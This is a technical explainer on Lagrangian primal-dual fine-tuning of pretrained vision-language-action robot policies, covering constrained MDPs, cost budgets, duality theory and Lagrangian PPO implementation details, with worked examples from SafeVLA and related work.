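# Lagrangian primal-dual fine-tuning of large pretrained robot action policies

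## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Lagrangian primal-dual fine-tuning retrains a robot's control network to do its task well while keeping the average harm the robot causes below a chosen limit. As the robot practices, the procedure records a reward for progress on the task and a separate penalty for each breach of a safety rule. It then trains the network on the reward minus a weighted penalty. The weight rises when the robot breaks the rules more than the limit allows and falls when it breaks them less. The method uses classical constrained optimization, which researchers began applying to large pretrained robot models in 2025.

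### A policy learned from demonstrations

The method fine-tunes vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot actions. A VLA is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most VLAs, a visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*).

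Developers train these models in stages. The encoder and the language model first learn from images and text gathered from the internet. Then comes a stage on robot demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot remotely or generate in simulation. The Open X-Embodiment collection holds about one million of them, from 22 kinds of robot, and OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, learned from that collection. The usual training objective at this stage is behavior cloning:

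$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $l$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ is the robot's observations up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took next. Minimizing the loss makes the policy more likely to choose the demonstrator's action.

That formula does not measure whether the robot finished the job. Errors also compound, because a small slip leaves the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where another slip is more likely. Reinforcement learning instead uses outcomes. The robot attempts the task many times, and the training program scores each attempt and updates the policy to make the actions that led to good scores more likely.

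*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Peking University project, applies constrained fine-tuning to a simulated household robot that has to find objects, pick them up, or fetch them from another room. It limits the cost assigned to five kinds of hazard: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles that are no longer in view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking over precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

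The baselines show that reinforcement learning on task reward alone can make a robot much more capable, but that reward does not discourage breakage. SPOC, a model that learned only by imitation, found the requested object in 43% of episodes and completed the fetch task in 14%. FLaRe, which fine-tunes pretrained VLAs by reinforcement learning on task reward alone, reached 82.2% and 60.5%. On the fetch task, the average cumulative cost (the sum of cost over an episode) rose from about 14 for SPOC to about 43 for FLaRe. On the search task it changed little, from 13.5 to 12.4.

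### Reward, cost and budget

The standard way to write down "do the task, within a limit on harm" is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the robot is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. In SafeVLA the cost for each hazard is 1 at a step where the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise; for hazards that unfold over several steps, such as a blind-spot collision, the 1 falls on the last of them. Adding up over an episode gives two averages for a policy $\pi$, the reward return and the cost return:

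$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. With a cost budget $b$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ matters for safety because it averages over episodes, so the constraint limits the robot's average harm but not the harm it does in any one episode. Ignoring discounting, a robot that incurs a cost of 10 in one of every ten episodes and no cost in the others has the same expected cost as a robot that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, so both satisfy a budget of 1.

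### Why one fixed penalty is hard to choose

A simpler method is to drop the constraint, choose a weight $w$, and train on reward minus $w$ times cost. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to the kitchen. The short route earns a return of 9 but passes a vase, which the robot hits in three out of ten episodes. The long route earns 6, and the robot hits nothing. Each hit adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 0.1 hits per episode.

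Under the penalty, the short route scores $9 - 0.3w$ and the long route scores 6, so the two tie at $w = 10$. With $w = 9$, training settles on the short route and the robot hits the vase at three times the permitted rate. With $w = 11$, it settles on the long route and uses none of the hit budget. Choosing the right weight requires knowing the difference in return and the hit rate in advance, which training was supposed to find out. The tie also depends on where the vase stands. If it were a little further from the path, so that the robot hit it only two times in ten, the tie would come at $w = 15$, and a weight of 11 would send the robot along the short route, where it would hit the vase at twice the permitted rate.

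Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, remark that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained small simulated robots on eight benchmark tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per combination. They found that the right weight depended on the task and, within one task, on the cost limit.

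Choosing the weight in hindsight did not fully solve this. Spoor and colleagues picked the best weight from the sweep for each of two cost limits per task and trained with it, but average cost still ended above the limit in 7 of the 16 settings. In one setting it was 506 against a limit of 400. In another it was only 4.75 against a limit of 25, which left most of the allowance unused. The plain automatic update, described below, ended above the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, never by more than 3 units of cost. It did not always earn the higher return, and no method was best throughout. But the sweep alone took 2,000 training runs at about 23 processor core-hours each. SafeVLA trains one policy for 15 to 25 million steps on eight high-end GPUs, so repeating that 25 times to find a weight would be impractical.

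### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method makes the weight part of the problem. Write $\lambda \ge 0$ for the Lagrange multiplier and define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

Now take the smallest value of $L$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$, with the policy held fixed. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ drives $L$ down without limit. If the policy is within budget, the smallest value comes at $\lambda = 0$ and equals $J_R$. Maximizing that smallest value over policies therefore gives back the constrained problem exactly. The useful step is to swap the order:

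$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner maximization is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, for which good algorithms exist. The outer problem is a search over one number per constraint.

In the cup example, the inner maximum is the larger of $9 - 0.3\lambda$ and 6, plus $0.1\lambda$ for the budget. Its smallest value is 7, at $\lambda = 10$. This is also the highest average return any policy can achieve within the budget. A policy achieves it by taking the short route in a third of episodes, which gives an average cost of exactly 0.1.

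The 10 is the return gained per extra unit of permitted cost, since mixing the routes under a budget $b$ of up to 0.3 yields a return of $6 + 10b$. At its optimal value, the multiplier is the exchange rate between harm and task performance at the current budget, which is the sense in which $\lambda$ is a price. This rate can change with the budget. In a task where a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, Spoor and colleagues found that return climbed steeply with permitted cost up to about 20 and hardly at all after that. For a one-legged hopper, return climbed steeply, levelled off, then climbed steeply again above a cost of about 300.

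### The two alternating updates

Solving the inner problem to completion for every value of $\lambda$ would be far too slow, so practical algorithms take a small step on the policy, then a small step on the multiplier, and repeat. The policy step normally uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO needs an estimate of the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better an action turned out than the policy's average behavior in the same situation. It also needs the probability ratio

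$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid l, h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the robot's recent history. The ratio compares how likely the action is under the updated policy and under the policy that collected the data. PPO then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

SafeVLA sets $\epsilon = 0.1$, so raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 10% doesn't improve the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage by more than 10%. Taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic because it ignores changes in the ratio that would improve the score beyond the clip range but counts those that make it worse. Clipping only removes the incentive for large changes. The robotics text *Optimization,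 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping is neither a hard limit on how far the policy moves nor a safety guarantee.

With that in hand, one round of primal-dual training consists of

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)\big]$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\theta_k) - b)\big)$$

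The first line is the primal update, which changes the policy using PPO's clipped objectives in place of the true returns. Dividing by $1+\lambda_k$ stops the step from growing as the multiplier rises. The second line is the dual update, also called dual ascent. It raises the multiplier by $\alpha$ times the excess when measured cost exceeds the budget, and lowers it, though never below zero, when cost is under budget. The budget does not depend on $\theta$, so it appears only in the second line. Zhang and colleagues omit it from their printed min-max objective, which taken literally would require zero cost, but include it in the multiplier update.

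The proofs that this alternation converges require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that training may therefore pass through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### What the theory covers

Swapping the order of min and max can raise the optimal value but never lower it, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. The second requirement is Slater's condition, which a robot standing still will often satisfy.

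The proof uses the fact that return and cost depend on a policy only through how often the robot takes each action in each state, and that both are linear in these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, so any blend of two achievable sets of frequencies is itself produced by some policy. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, with diminishing gains as the budget grows, and this concavity makes the duality gap zero.

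The theorem allows any policy, but a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a multiple of $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the network may be from the policy it approximates. With SafeVLA's discount factor of 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies $\epsilon_\pi$ by 100. They concede that most networks in use are not universal in the sense the bound requires, since many output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. SafeVLA's base model avoids that limitation because it chooses from a discrete list of actions, but it acts on camera images and a window of recent history, whereas the theorem concerns policies with access to the full state.

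Paternain and colleagues' convergence result for the training algorithm also requires every policy update to come within a fixed margin of the best possible policy at the current $\lambda$. A few gradient steps on a large pretrained network don't guarantee this, especially when a KL anchor (a penalty or limit on drift from the pretrained policy) holds the network near its starting point. Paternain and colleagues suspect that the duality gap would remain zero under a limit on policy divergence, but they did not prove it.

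They also ran a small test, similar to the cup example, in which an agent on a grid can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. When they solved the policy problem exactly in each round, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single gradient step, as in practical training, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it gets close to zero. A coarser representation of the grid widened the gap, and with a very coarse one the agent could not learn a successful policy.

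Strong duality can also fail when the constraint has to hold for a range of possible dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked counterexample with a positive duality gap that closes only when the uncertainty disappears. This is a concern for robots trained in simulation and used in the real world, where the dynamics may differ.

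Even when the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier may not determine the optimal policy. In the cup example, every mixture of the two routes scores the same at $\lambda = 10$, including the policy that always takes the short route. Just below 10, training favors the short route, cost is 0.2 over budget, and the multiplier rises. Just above 10, training favors the long route, cost is 0.1 under budget, and the multiplier falls. If the policy switches fully each time, it takes the short route in about a third of the rounds and the average cost meets the budget, but no single round produces the policy that mixes the two routes.

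Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same behavior in a three-state problem where an agent must divide its time between two regions. They proved that actions taken while the multiplier keeps adjusting satisfy the constraints in the long run and come close to the best return. They also showed that, in general, the policy at any given round cannot be assumed to be near optimal, although this problem disappears when only one policy is best at the right multiplier. Developers deploy a single saved policy, usually a late one, so even if the constraint cost averaged exactly the budget during training, they may still deploy the policy that passes the vase every time.

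## Setting the cost budget

The cup example came with a budget of 0.1 hits per episode, but developers who fine-tune a real policy have to choose $b$ themselves. They can pick the number directly or derive it from another policy's cost. They also have to decide whether later violations count for less and whether each hazard gets its own limit, and then check whether the robot can meet the budget.

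### An absolute number or a share of a baseline

The meaning of an absolute budget depends on how the developers measure cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes a VLA inside a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. A second network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. On one tabletop task, the trained policy reduced this predicted cost to 0.101, about half the budget. In the benchmark simulator, the same policy still touched the obstacle in 28% of episodes on that task and averaged 8.72 steps in contact. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not prove that the robot meets the original constraint.

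Zhang and colleagues trained the reward-only baseline, FLaRe, until its cost levelled off, then set the budget at 20% of that cost. On the search task, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.5982, so the budget was 2.31964, the value in their published training command. They describe this rule as common practice in safe reinforcement learning and as a way to avoid arbitrary absolute values.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the same budgets, 2.32 for the search task and 8.67 for the fetch task. It penalizes cost only in situations that a learned safety model flags as dangerous, but it still raises or lowers a multiplier depending on whether cost is above or below the budget. The fetch budget is 20% of 43.364, FLaRe's cost on that task in the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues.

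A relative budget adjusts to the difficulty of the task, but it requires a full baseline run first. Tayal and Nambi used about 400 GPU-hours to train their method on the search task and 700 on the fetch task, and a baseline run of the same length would probably need a similar amount. The budget is also less exact than its decimal places imply. FLaRe's cost on the search task was 12.356 in the final evaluation, and 20% of that is 2.47.

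A bigger weakness is that a less safe baseline produces a larger budget. The table compares the 20% budget with the cost of SPOC, the pretrained model that was fine-tuned.

| Task | Pretrained cost | Reward-only cost | 20% budget | Budget as a share of pretrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 13.50 | 11.60 | 2.32 | 17% |
| Pick up | 10.29 | 7.08 | 1.42 | 14% |
| Fetch | 13.97 | 43.36 | 8.67 | 62% |

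The pick-up budget comes from applying the rule to FLaRe's evaluated cost. On the fetch task, where reward-only training had tripled the cost, the budget is only 38% below the robot's cost before reinforcement learning. On the search task, the same rule gives a budget 83% below that baseline. The fetch budget may be somewhat stricter than the 38% suggests, because the pretrained robot rarely completed a fetch and may have had fewer chances to knock things over.

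A relative budget also doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable. A budget of 2.32 allows a little over two rule-breaking steps per search, so a robot that ran 20 searches a day could break a rule at 46 steps every day and stay within budget. Those steps could include scraping a door frame or touching a lit stove. Meeting the 20% rule guarantees a large reduction from a baseline that nobody trained to be careful, but the rule isn't a safety standard. To set one, developers would have to start from the harm that the robot's users can tolerate and derive the budget from that.

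Zhang and colleagues also varied the percentage on the search task, training with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, or about 1.16, 2.32 and 5.80. Over this range, tighter budgets produced lower measured cost. They report that the 10% budget might slightly reduce task success and chose 20% as a balance. These results cover only one task. The trade-off curves that Spoor and colleagues measured bent at different costs on different tasks, so a percentage that reduces success only slightly on searching could reduce it much more on fetching.

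### Discounted or undiscounted cost

The constraint as Zhang and colleagues define it limits discounted cost, while their evaluation adds up cost without discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step $t$ has weight $0.99^t$ in the discounted sum. The weight is about 0.90 at step 10 and 0.50 at step 69. At step 300 it is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

so a collision there adds about 0.05 to the discounted cost and 1 to the evaluated cost.

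Episodes can last 600 steps, which makes the gap large enough to switch the constraint off. Suppose the reward-only baseline spreads its 11.6 violations evenly over a full-length episode. The average discount weight over 600 steps is about 0.17, so the discounted cost is about 1.9. This is already under the budget of 2.32, so the multiplier would fall to zero without any improvement in safety. If the episode lasts only 300 steps, the same violations happen earlier on average and give a discounted cost of about 3.7, which is over budget.

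The multiplier in this experiment probably responds to undiscounted cost. Zhang and colleagues took the budget from FLaRe's cumulative cost and plotted average cumulative cost against it during training, and measured cost ended far below the baseline's. Other work states the choice explicitly. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) limits the expected undiscounted cumulative cost of an episode. SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates the multiplier every epoch from the total cost violation of the current episodes, according to its *Lagrangian Methods* documentation.

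Using undiscounted totals for the budget and the multiplier makes both comparable with the evaluation. The policy update still applies a discount, but measures it from each action rather than from the start of the episode. A collision at step 300 counts almost fully against the move at step 299, but only at about 5% against a choice made at the start, such as which doorway to take. The robot can therefore learn to brake before an obstacle more easily than it can learn to choose a safer route.

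Undiscounted totals also depend on episode length. Tayal and Nambi trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, in episodes of at most 100 steps with a budget of 3.0, and evaluated it in episodes of up to 400 steps. A robot that broke rules at the same rate in both could meet the budget in training and reach a cost of 12 in evaluation. Their robot averaged 6.90 in evaluation, which is more than twice the budget but does not show that it missed the budget in training. Developers can avoid this problem by using the same step limit in training and evaluation, or by stating the budget as a rate per step.

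### One total or one limit per hazard

The formal problem that Zhang and colleagues state has a separate budget $b_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each hazard. Their training recipe is simpler. At each step it adds the costs of all five hazards,

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} c_t^{(k)}$$

and then compares the total with one budget and adjusts one multiplier. The published training command likewise accepts a single cost limit.

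These two versions can permit very different behavior. Corner and blind-spot collisions made up about 96% of the reward-only baseline's cost, while dangerous equipment contributed 0.02 per episode, or one contact in 50 episodes. Under a single limit of 2.32, a robot could touch a stove once in every episode, 50 times as often as the baseline, as long as its other violations came to no more than 1.32. The multiplier weights a stove contact and a bumped chair equally, so training favors removing whichever violations can be avoided with the least loss of reward, which could well be the frequent minor ones. All five kinds of violation fell below the pretrained model's level in the experiment, but the single limit did not require that.

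With separate limits, the multiplier on stove contact rises until stove contact is within its own limit. Each multiplier then needs a suitable scale, because rare hazards have tiny budgets. Applying the 20% rule to stove contact alone gives a budget of 0.004 per episode. With the multiplier step size that Zhang and colleagues used, 0.035, the baseline's excess of 0.016 would raise the stove multiplier by 0.00056 per update. The excess on the summed cost would raise a shared multiplier by about 0.32 per update, almost 600 times as much.

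Dividing each excess by its own limit removes this difference:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_j + \alpha\,\frac{\hat{C}_j - b_j}{b_j}\Big)$$

Here $\hat{C}_j$ is the average episode cost for constraint $j$. Both excesses in the example are four times their limits, so both multipliers now rise by 0.14 per update. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (2026) uses this scaling with three constraints and trains a separate network to predict each cost. The paper is an example of how to set up the multipliers, but its learning agent selects a reasoning configuration for a VLA on each task and does not retrain the robot's actions, so its results don't show how well the setup works for fine-tuning.

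Scaling does not make rare events easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues run 32 simulated robots for 128 steps between policy updates, which is 4,096 steps or about seven full-length episodes. A robot that met the stove budget exactly would touch a stove once in 250 episodes, so most updates would record no contact. The multiplier needs an average over many more episodes than one update supplies. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* updates the multiplier only after a fixed number of completed episodes, and a rare hazard would require a long wait between updates.

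Developers can also keep one total and give serious violations a larger cost. Zhang and colleagues say their framework would work with weighted costs, but they chose not to use them because they consider severity dependent on context. Breaking glassware in a laboratory, for example, is worse than dropping a cup at home. Tayal and Nambi weight the hazards when they score camera images for the same tasks, from 2 for blind spots and 3 for corners up to 5 for dangerous equipment. Weights of that size would hardly change a summed budget. Applied to the baseline's violations, they would raise dangerous equipment's share of the total from under 0.2% to 0.3%. Each stove contact would need a weight of about 390 for stove contacts to count as much as corner collisions did in the baseline.

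### Whether the robot can meet the budget

If training cannot produce a policy with cost at or below $b$, the excess $J_C - b$ is positive at every update and the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose the lowest achievable cost on the search task were 3, against the budget of 2.32. With a step size of 0.035, $\lambda$ would grow by at least 0.024 per update. A run of 15 million steps has roughly 3,700 updates, so $\lambda$ would reach about 87. Because the policy step divides by $1+\lambda$, reward would then have about 1% of the weight, and the robot would lose its ability to do the task while still exceeding the budget.

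*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of OmniSafe, a library Zhang and colleagues used for training, explains that the penalty makes infeasible solutions suboptimal. That helps only when a feasible solution exists. Standing still often provides one, but not always. The robot may begin an episode already touching furniture, or a person may walk into it. A KL anchor may hold the policy too close to a pretrained model that always moves. And if a learned cost detector flags three harmless steps in every episode, no behavior can get the recorded cost below 3.

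Developers can directly test whether a budget is achievable by training on cost alone. They start from the same pretrained model, keep the same anchor and number of steps, and measure undiscounted cost over a few hundred new episodes. If cost stays above the budget, raising the multiplier is unlikely to help, and they have to loosen the budget, relax the anchor or repair the cost detector.

A pass is weaker evidence, because a robot that doesn't move may also pass. A stricter test swaps the roles of reward and cost, minimizing cost while requiring, say, an 80% success rate. The resulting cost estimates the lowest budget that still allows useful work.

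A short training run can make a cost budget look unreachable when the policy may only need more training, or easy to meet when it may become binding once the robot learns the task. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a speed restriction and a cost budget of 25, dividing each robot's joints among several controllers. After one million steps, a multi-agent version of Lagrangian PPO met the budget on two of three robots, but with very low reward, because the robots had not yet learned to move fast. After ten million steps, it met the budget on all three and earned far more reward.

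Capping the multiplier stops the runaway growth and also limits integral windup, in which a multiplier that has climbed too high takes a long time to come back down. Tayal and Nambi cap theirs at 15. The cap does not guarantee that the robot meets the budget. When they trained a robot arm to reach a target past an upright cylinder, the budget was 2.0 and the evaluated cost was 3.50. A variant that learned from a plain collision signal instead of graded safety scores had a cost of 1.20, so the budget was achievable. That variant succeeded in 25% of episodes, compared with 45% for the version that exceeded the budget.

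## Updating the policy with reward and cost together

Once the budget is set, each round of training must use the costs the robot incurs to update its policy. Lagrangian PPO keeps separate estimates for reward and cost and combines them just before each policy update.

### One iteration of Lagrangian PPO

The steps below follow the Lagrangian PPO code in OmniSafe, with the settings that Zhang and colleagues list for their robot.

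1. The current policy controls 32 simulated robots, four on each of eight GPUs, for 128 steps each. At every step the program stores the observation, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, the reward and the cost.
2. Two value networks estimate what lies ahead of each stored step. The reward value network $V_R$ predicts the discounted reward still to come, and the cost value network $V_C$ predicts the discounted cost still to come.
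3. From these predictions the program computes two advantages for each action, $\hat{A}^R_t$ for reward and $\hat{A}^C_t$ for cost.
4. The program compares average cost per episode with the budget and raises or lowers the multiplier, which starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.035.
5. It merges the two advantages into one number per action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}^R_t - \lambda\,\hat{A}^C_t}{1+\lambda}$$

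6. The optimizer makes four passes over the 4,096 stored steps. It changes the policy to increase PPO's clipped objective, with a clip range of 0.1 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. At the same learning rate, it trains the value networks to match the rewards and costs that followed each step.
7. The program discards the stored steps, because they came from a policy that no longer exists, and collects new ones.

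PPO implementations often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Zhang and colleagues set its weight to 0. A pretrained policy already acts sensibly, so it needs less randomness to discover what works than a policy trained from scratch, and random moves near fragile objects can break them.

### The cost value network

The advantage calculation starts from a one-step surprise:

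$$\delta^C_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(h_{t+1}) - V_C(h_t)$$

This number is positive when a step brought more cost, or a worse outlook, than the cost value network predicted. The program then adds the surprises at later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}^C_t = \delta^C_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta^C_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta^C_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The reward advantage is computed the same way, with generalized advantage estimation. Most papers write $\kappa$ as $\lambda$, but that $\lambda$ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.95$, so the weight on a later temporal-difference error halves about every 11 steps.

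Suppose a robot rolls toward a table with a vase near the edge. The step raises $V_R$ from 5.0 to 5.2, because the robot is closer to its goal, and $V_C$ from 0.5 to 0.8, because it is closer to the vase. The step itself produces no reward or cost. The reward surprise is about 0.15 and the cost surprise about 0.29. Using only these one-step surprises, the merged advantage is about $+0.07$ at $\lambda = 0.2$, so training makes the step more likely. At $\lambda = 1$ it is about $-0.07$, so training makes the step less likely. The sign changes at $\lambda \approx 0.5$.

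The cost value network therefore lets training discourage the actions that lead to a collision as well as the collision itself, but only if its predictions are good. A prediction error 50 steps after an action enters that action's advantage with a weight of only about 0.05, so if $V_C$ does not predict the collision in advance, choices made long before it are barely penalized. The network must also estimate all costs after step 128 of each stored stretch, which covers only about a fifth of a full 600-step episode.

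Rare hazards make this harder. At the reward-only baseline's rate, the robots touch dangerous equipment in only about one iteration in seven, so the network trains mostly on zeros for that hazard and may learn to predict zero. Zhang and colleagues sum the hazard costs, so they need only one cost value network. Setting a separate limit for each hazard would require a separate prediction for each. FSRL, another open library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps one value network for reward and one for each cost.

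### What the division by 1+λ does

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the weights sum to one. At the starting multiplier of 0.001, reward has 99.9% of the weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the two are equal, and at $\lambda = 9$ cost has 90%.

For any fixed $\lambda$, dividing by the positive number $1+\lambda$ does not change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the update relative to settings that stay fixed. Without the division, the total weight at $\lambda = 9$ would be ten times its starting value. Zhang and colleagues shorten any gradient longer than 0.5, and a growing loss would trigger this more and more often. They also give the value networks' loss a fixed weight of 0.5, so a growing policy loss would outweigh it in any layers the policy and value networks share. If the optimizer is Adam, which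 rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, a slow change in overall scale largely cancels out, and the division matters mainly for keeping the policy loss in proportion to the other losses.

The drawback is that the robot improves at its task only slowly while the multiplier stays high.

The order of steps 4 and 5 differs between implementations. The OmniSafe code updates the multiplier before the policy, whereas the library's tutorial, *Lagrangian Methods*, places the multiplier update after all the policy updates. Usually this is a lag of one iteration, but it can matter at the start. On the search task, the pretrained policy's cost was 13.5 against a budget of 2.32. The plain dual update would raise $\lambda$ from 0.001 to about 0.39, so cost would have 28% of the weight in the first policy update if the multiplier were updated first, or 0.1% if it were updated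 second.

SafePO's example code uses the same starting value and step size for $\lambda$ as Zhang and colleagues list, but it passes the cost excess through Adam. Adam's first step is about as large as the step size, regardless of the excess, so after one update $\lambda$ would reach only about 0.036 and cost would have about 3.5% of the weight. Developers who copy the two settings without Adam would get a different run.

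### A flaw in the printed cost loss

Zhang and colleagues print a loss that differs from the merged advantage in step 5. They clip reward and cost separately and then subtract one from the other. Writing $\bar\rho$ for the ratio clipped to the range 0.9 to 1.1, minimizing their loss means maximizing

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\hat{A}^R,\ \bar\rho\hat{A}^R\big) - \lambda\,\min\big(\rho\hat{A}^C,\ \bar\rho\hat{A}^C\big)\Big]$$

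Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped surrogate estimates is the cautious choice for reward, as in ordinary PPO. Because training aims to reduce cost, the minimum is the more optimistic estimate there, and the maximum would be the cautious choice.

The two versions give the same result when the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1. The table compares them outside that range for a cost advantage of $+2$ (an action with higher cost than average) and $-2$ (one safer than average).

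| Action | Ratio | Printed loss, with the minimum | Loss with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costlier than average | 0.7 (already less likely) | Keeps pushing the probability down | Stops |
| Costlier than average | 1.3 (has become more likely) | No gradient | Pushes the probability down |
| Safer than average | 1.3 (already more likely) | Keeps pushing the probability up | Stops |
| Safer than average | 0.7 (has become less likely) | No gradient | Pushes the probability up |

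In the second row, for example, the unclipped term is $1.3 \times 2 = 2.6$ and the clipped term is $1.1 \times 2 = 2.2$. The minimum, 2.2, does not depend on the ratio, so this sample does nothing to make the costly action less likely. In the first row, the terms are 1.4 and 1.8. The minimum, 1.4, still falls as the ratio falls, so this sample keeps pushing the ratio down without limit.

The printed loss therefore no longer limits changes that lower cost, as PPO normally would, and no longer corrects changes that raise it. Ratios can move in the wrong direction because the same network handles every situation, so an update that suits one kitchen can change the robot's choices in another. The reward term can also make a costly action more likely.

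Even with the reward term, the printed loss can fail to discourage an action whose weighted cost outweighs its reward. For example, an action may have a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, at $\lambda = 2$, and a ratio that has drifted to 1.2. The reward and cost terms are both flat, because the ratio is above 1.1 and both advantages are positive, so the printed loss gives no gradient for this action. The merged advantage is $(1-2)/3 \approx -0.33$, so the update should lower the action's probability, and it does if PPO clips the merged advantage.

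Clipping the merged advantage gives the right behavior whether that advantage is positive or negative and whether the action's probability ratio has risen or fallen, because PPO's ordinary rule then applies to a single number. Clipping the reward and cost terms separately, with a maximum instead of a minimum in the cost term, is more cautious. If an action had a positive reward advantage but a larger weighted cost advantage, and its ratio had fallen to 0.8, the cost term would be flat while the reward term still pulled the probability up. The ratio would then drift back toward the lower clipping limit of 0.9, even though the merged advantage is negative.

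FSRL clips the reward term but not the cost term. The cost gradient therefore always points toward lower cost and never disappears, but the loss doesn't limit how far the cost term can move the policy. To limit this change, FSRL estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current policy and the one that collected the data after each pass over the data. It ends the update if the estimate exceeds a threshold (0.03 by default).

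The printed equations do not show which loss Zhang and colleagues used. OmniSafe, one of the two training frameworks they name, merges the advantages first by default, but a robot project built on it may have used a different loss. Their published training command does not select a loss either. Anyone reproducing the method should read the loss function in the training code and use the merged form if the code differs from the printed equations.

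The flaw's effect would depend on how often ratios leave the clip range. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an iteration, so the first gradient steps are the same under every version and only later steps differ. Developers can log the share of samples outside the range. If that share is large while $\lambda$ is high, the policy could move much further from its starting point under the printed loss than one would expect from a clip range of 0.1.

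### Computing action probabilities in large models

The model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned is small compared with OpenVLA, and it picks each move from a fixed list, so it gives the probability of each action directly. The incentive to use reinforcement learning is strong for larger models, since Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that improving performance by imitation requires exponentially more high-quality demonstrations. But PPO's ratio requires the probability of each action, which not every large model provides.

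Models that output action tokens, which represent movements as entries in a vocabulary, give a probability for each token, and the product of these is the probability of the whole action. *SafeDojo* uses a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA, that predicts discrete action tokens, because this makes the log-probabilities available. *SafeDojo* also ran reward-only PPO and the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same model as baselines, so Lagrangian PPO has already been run on a model of this class.

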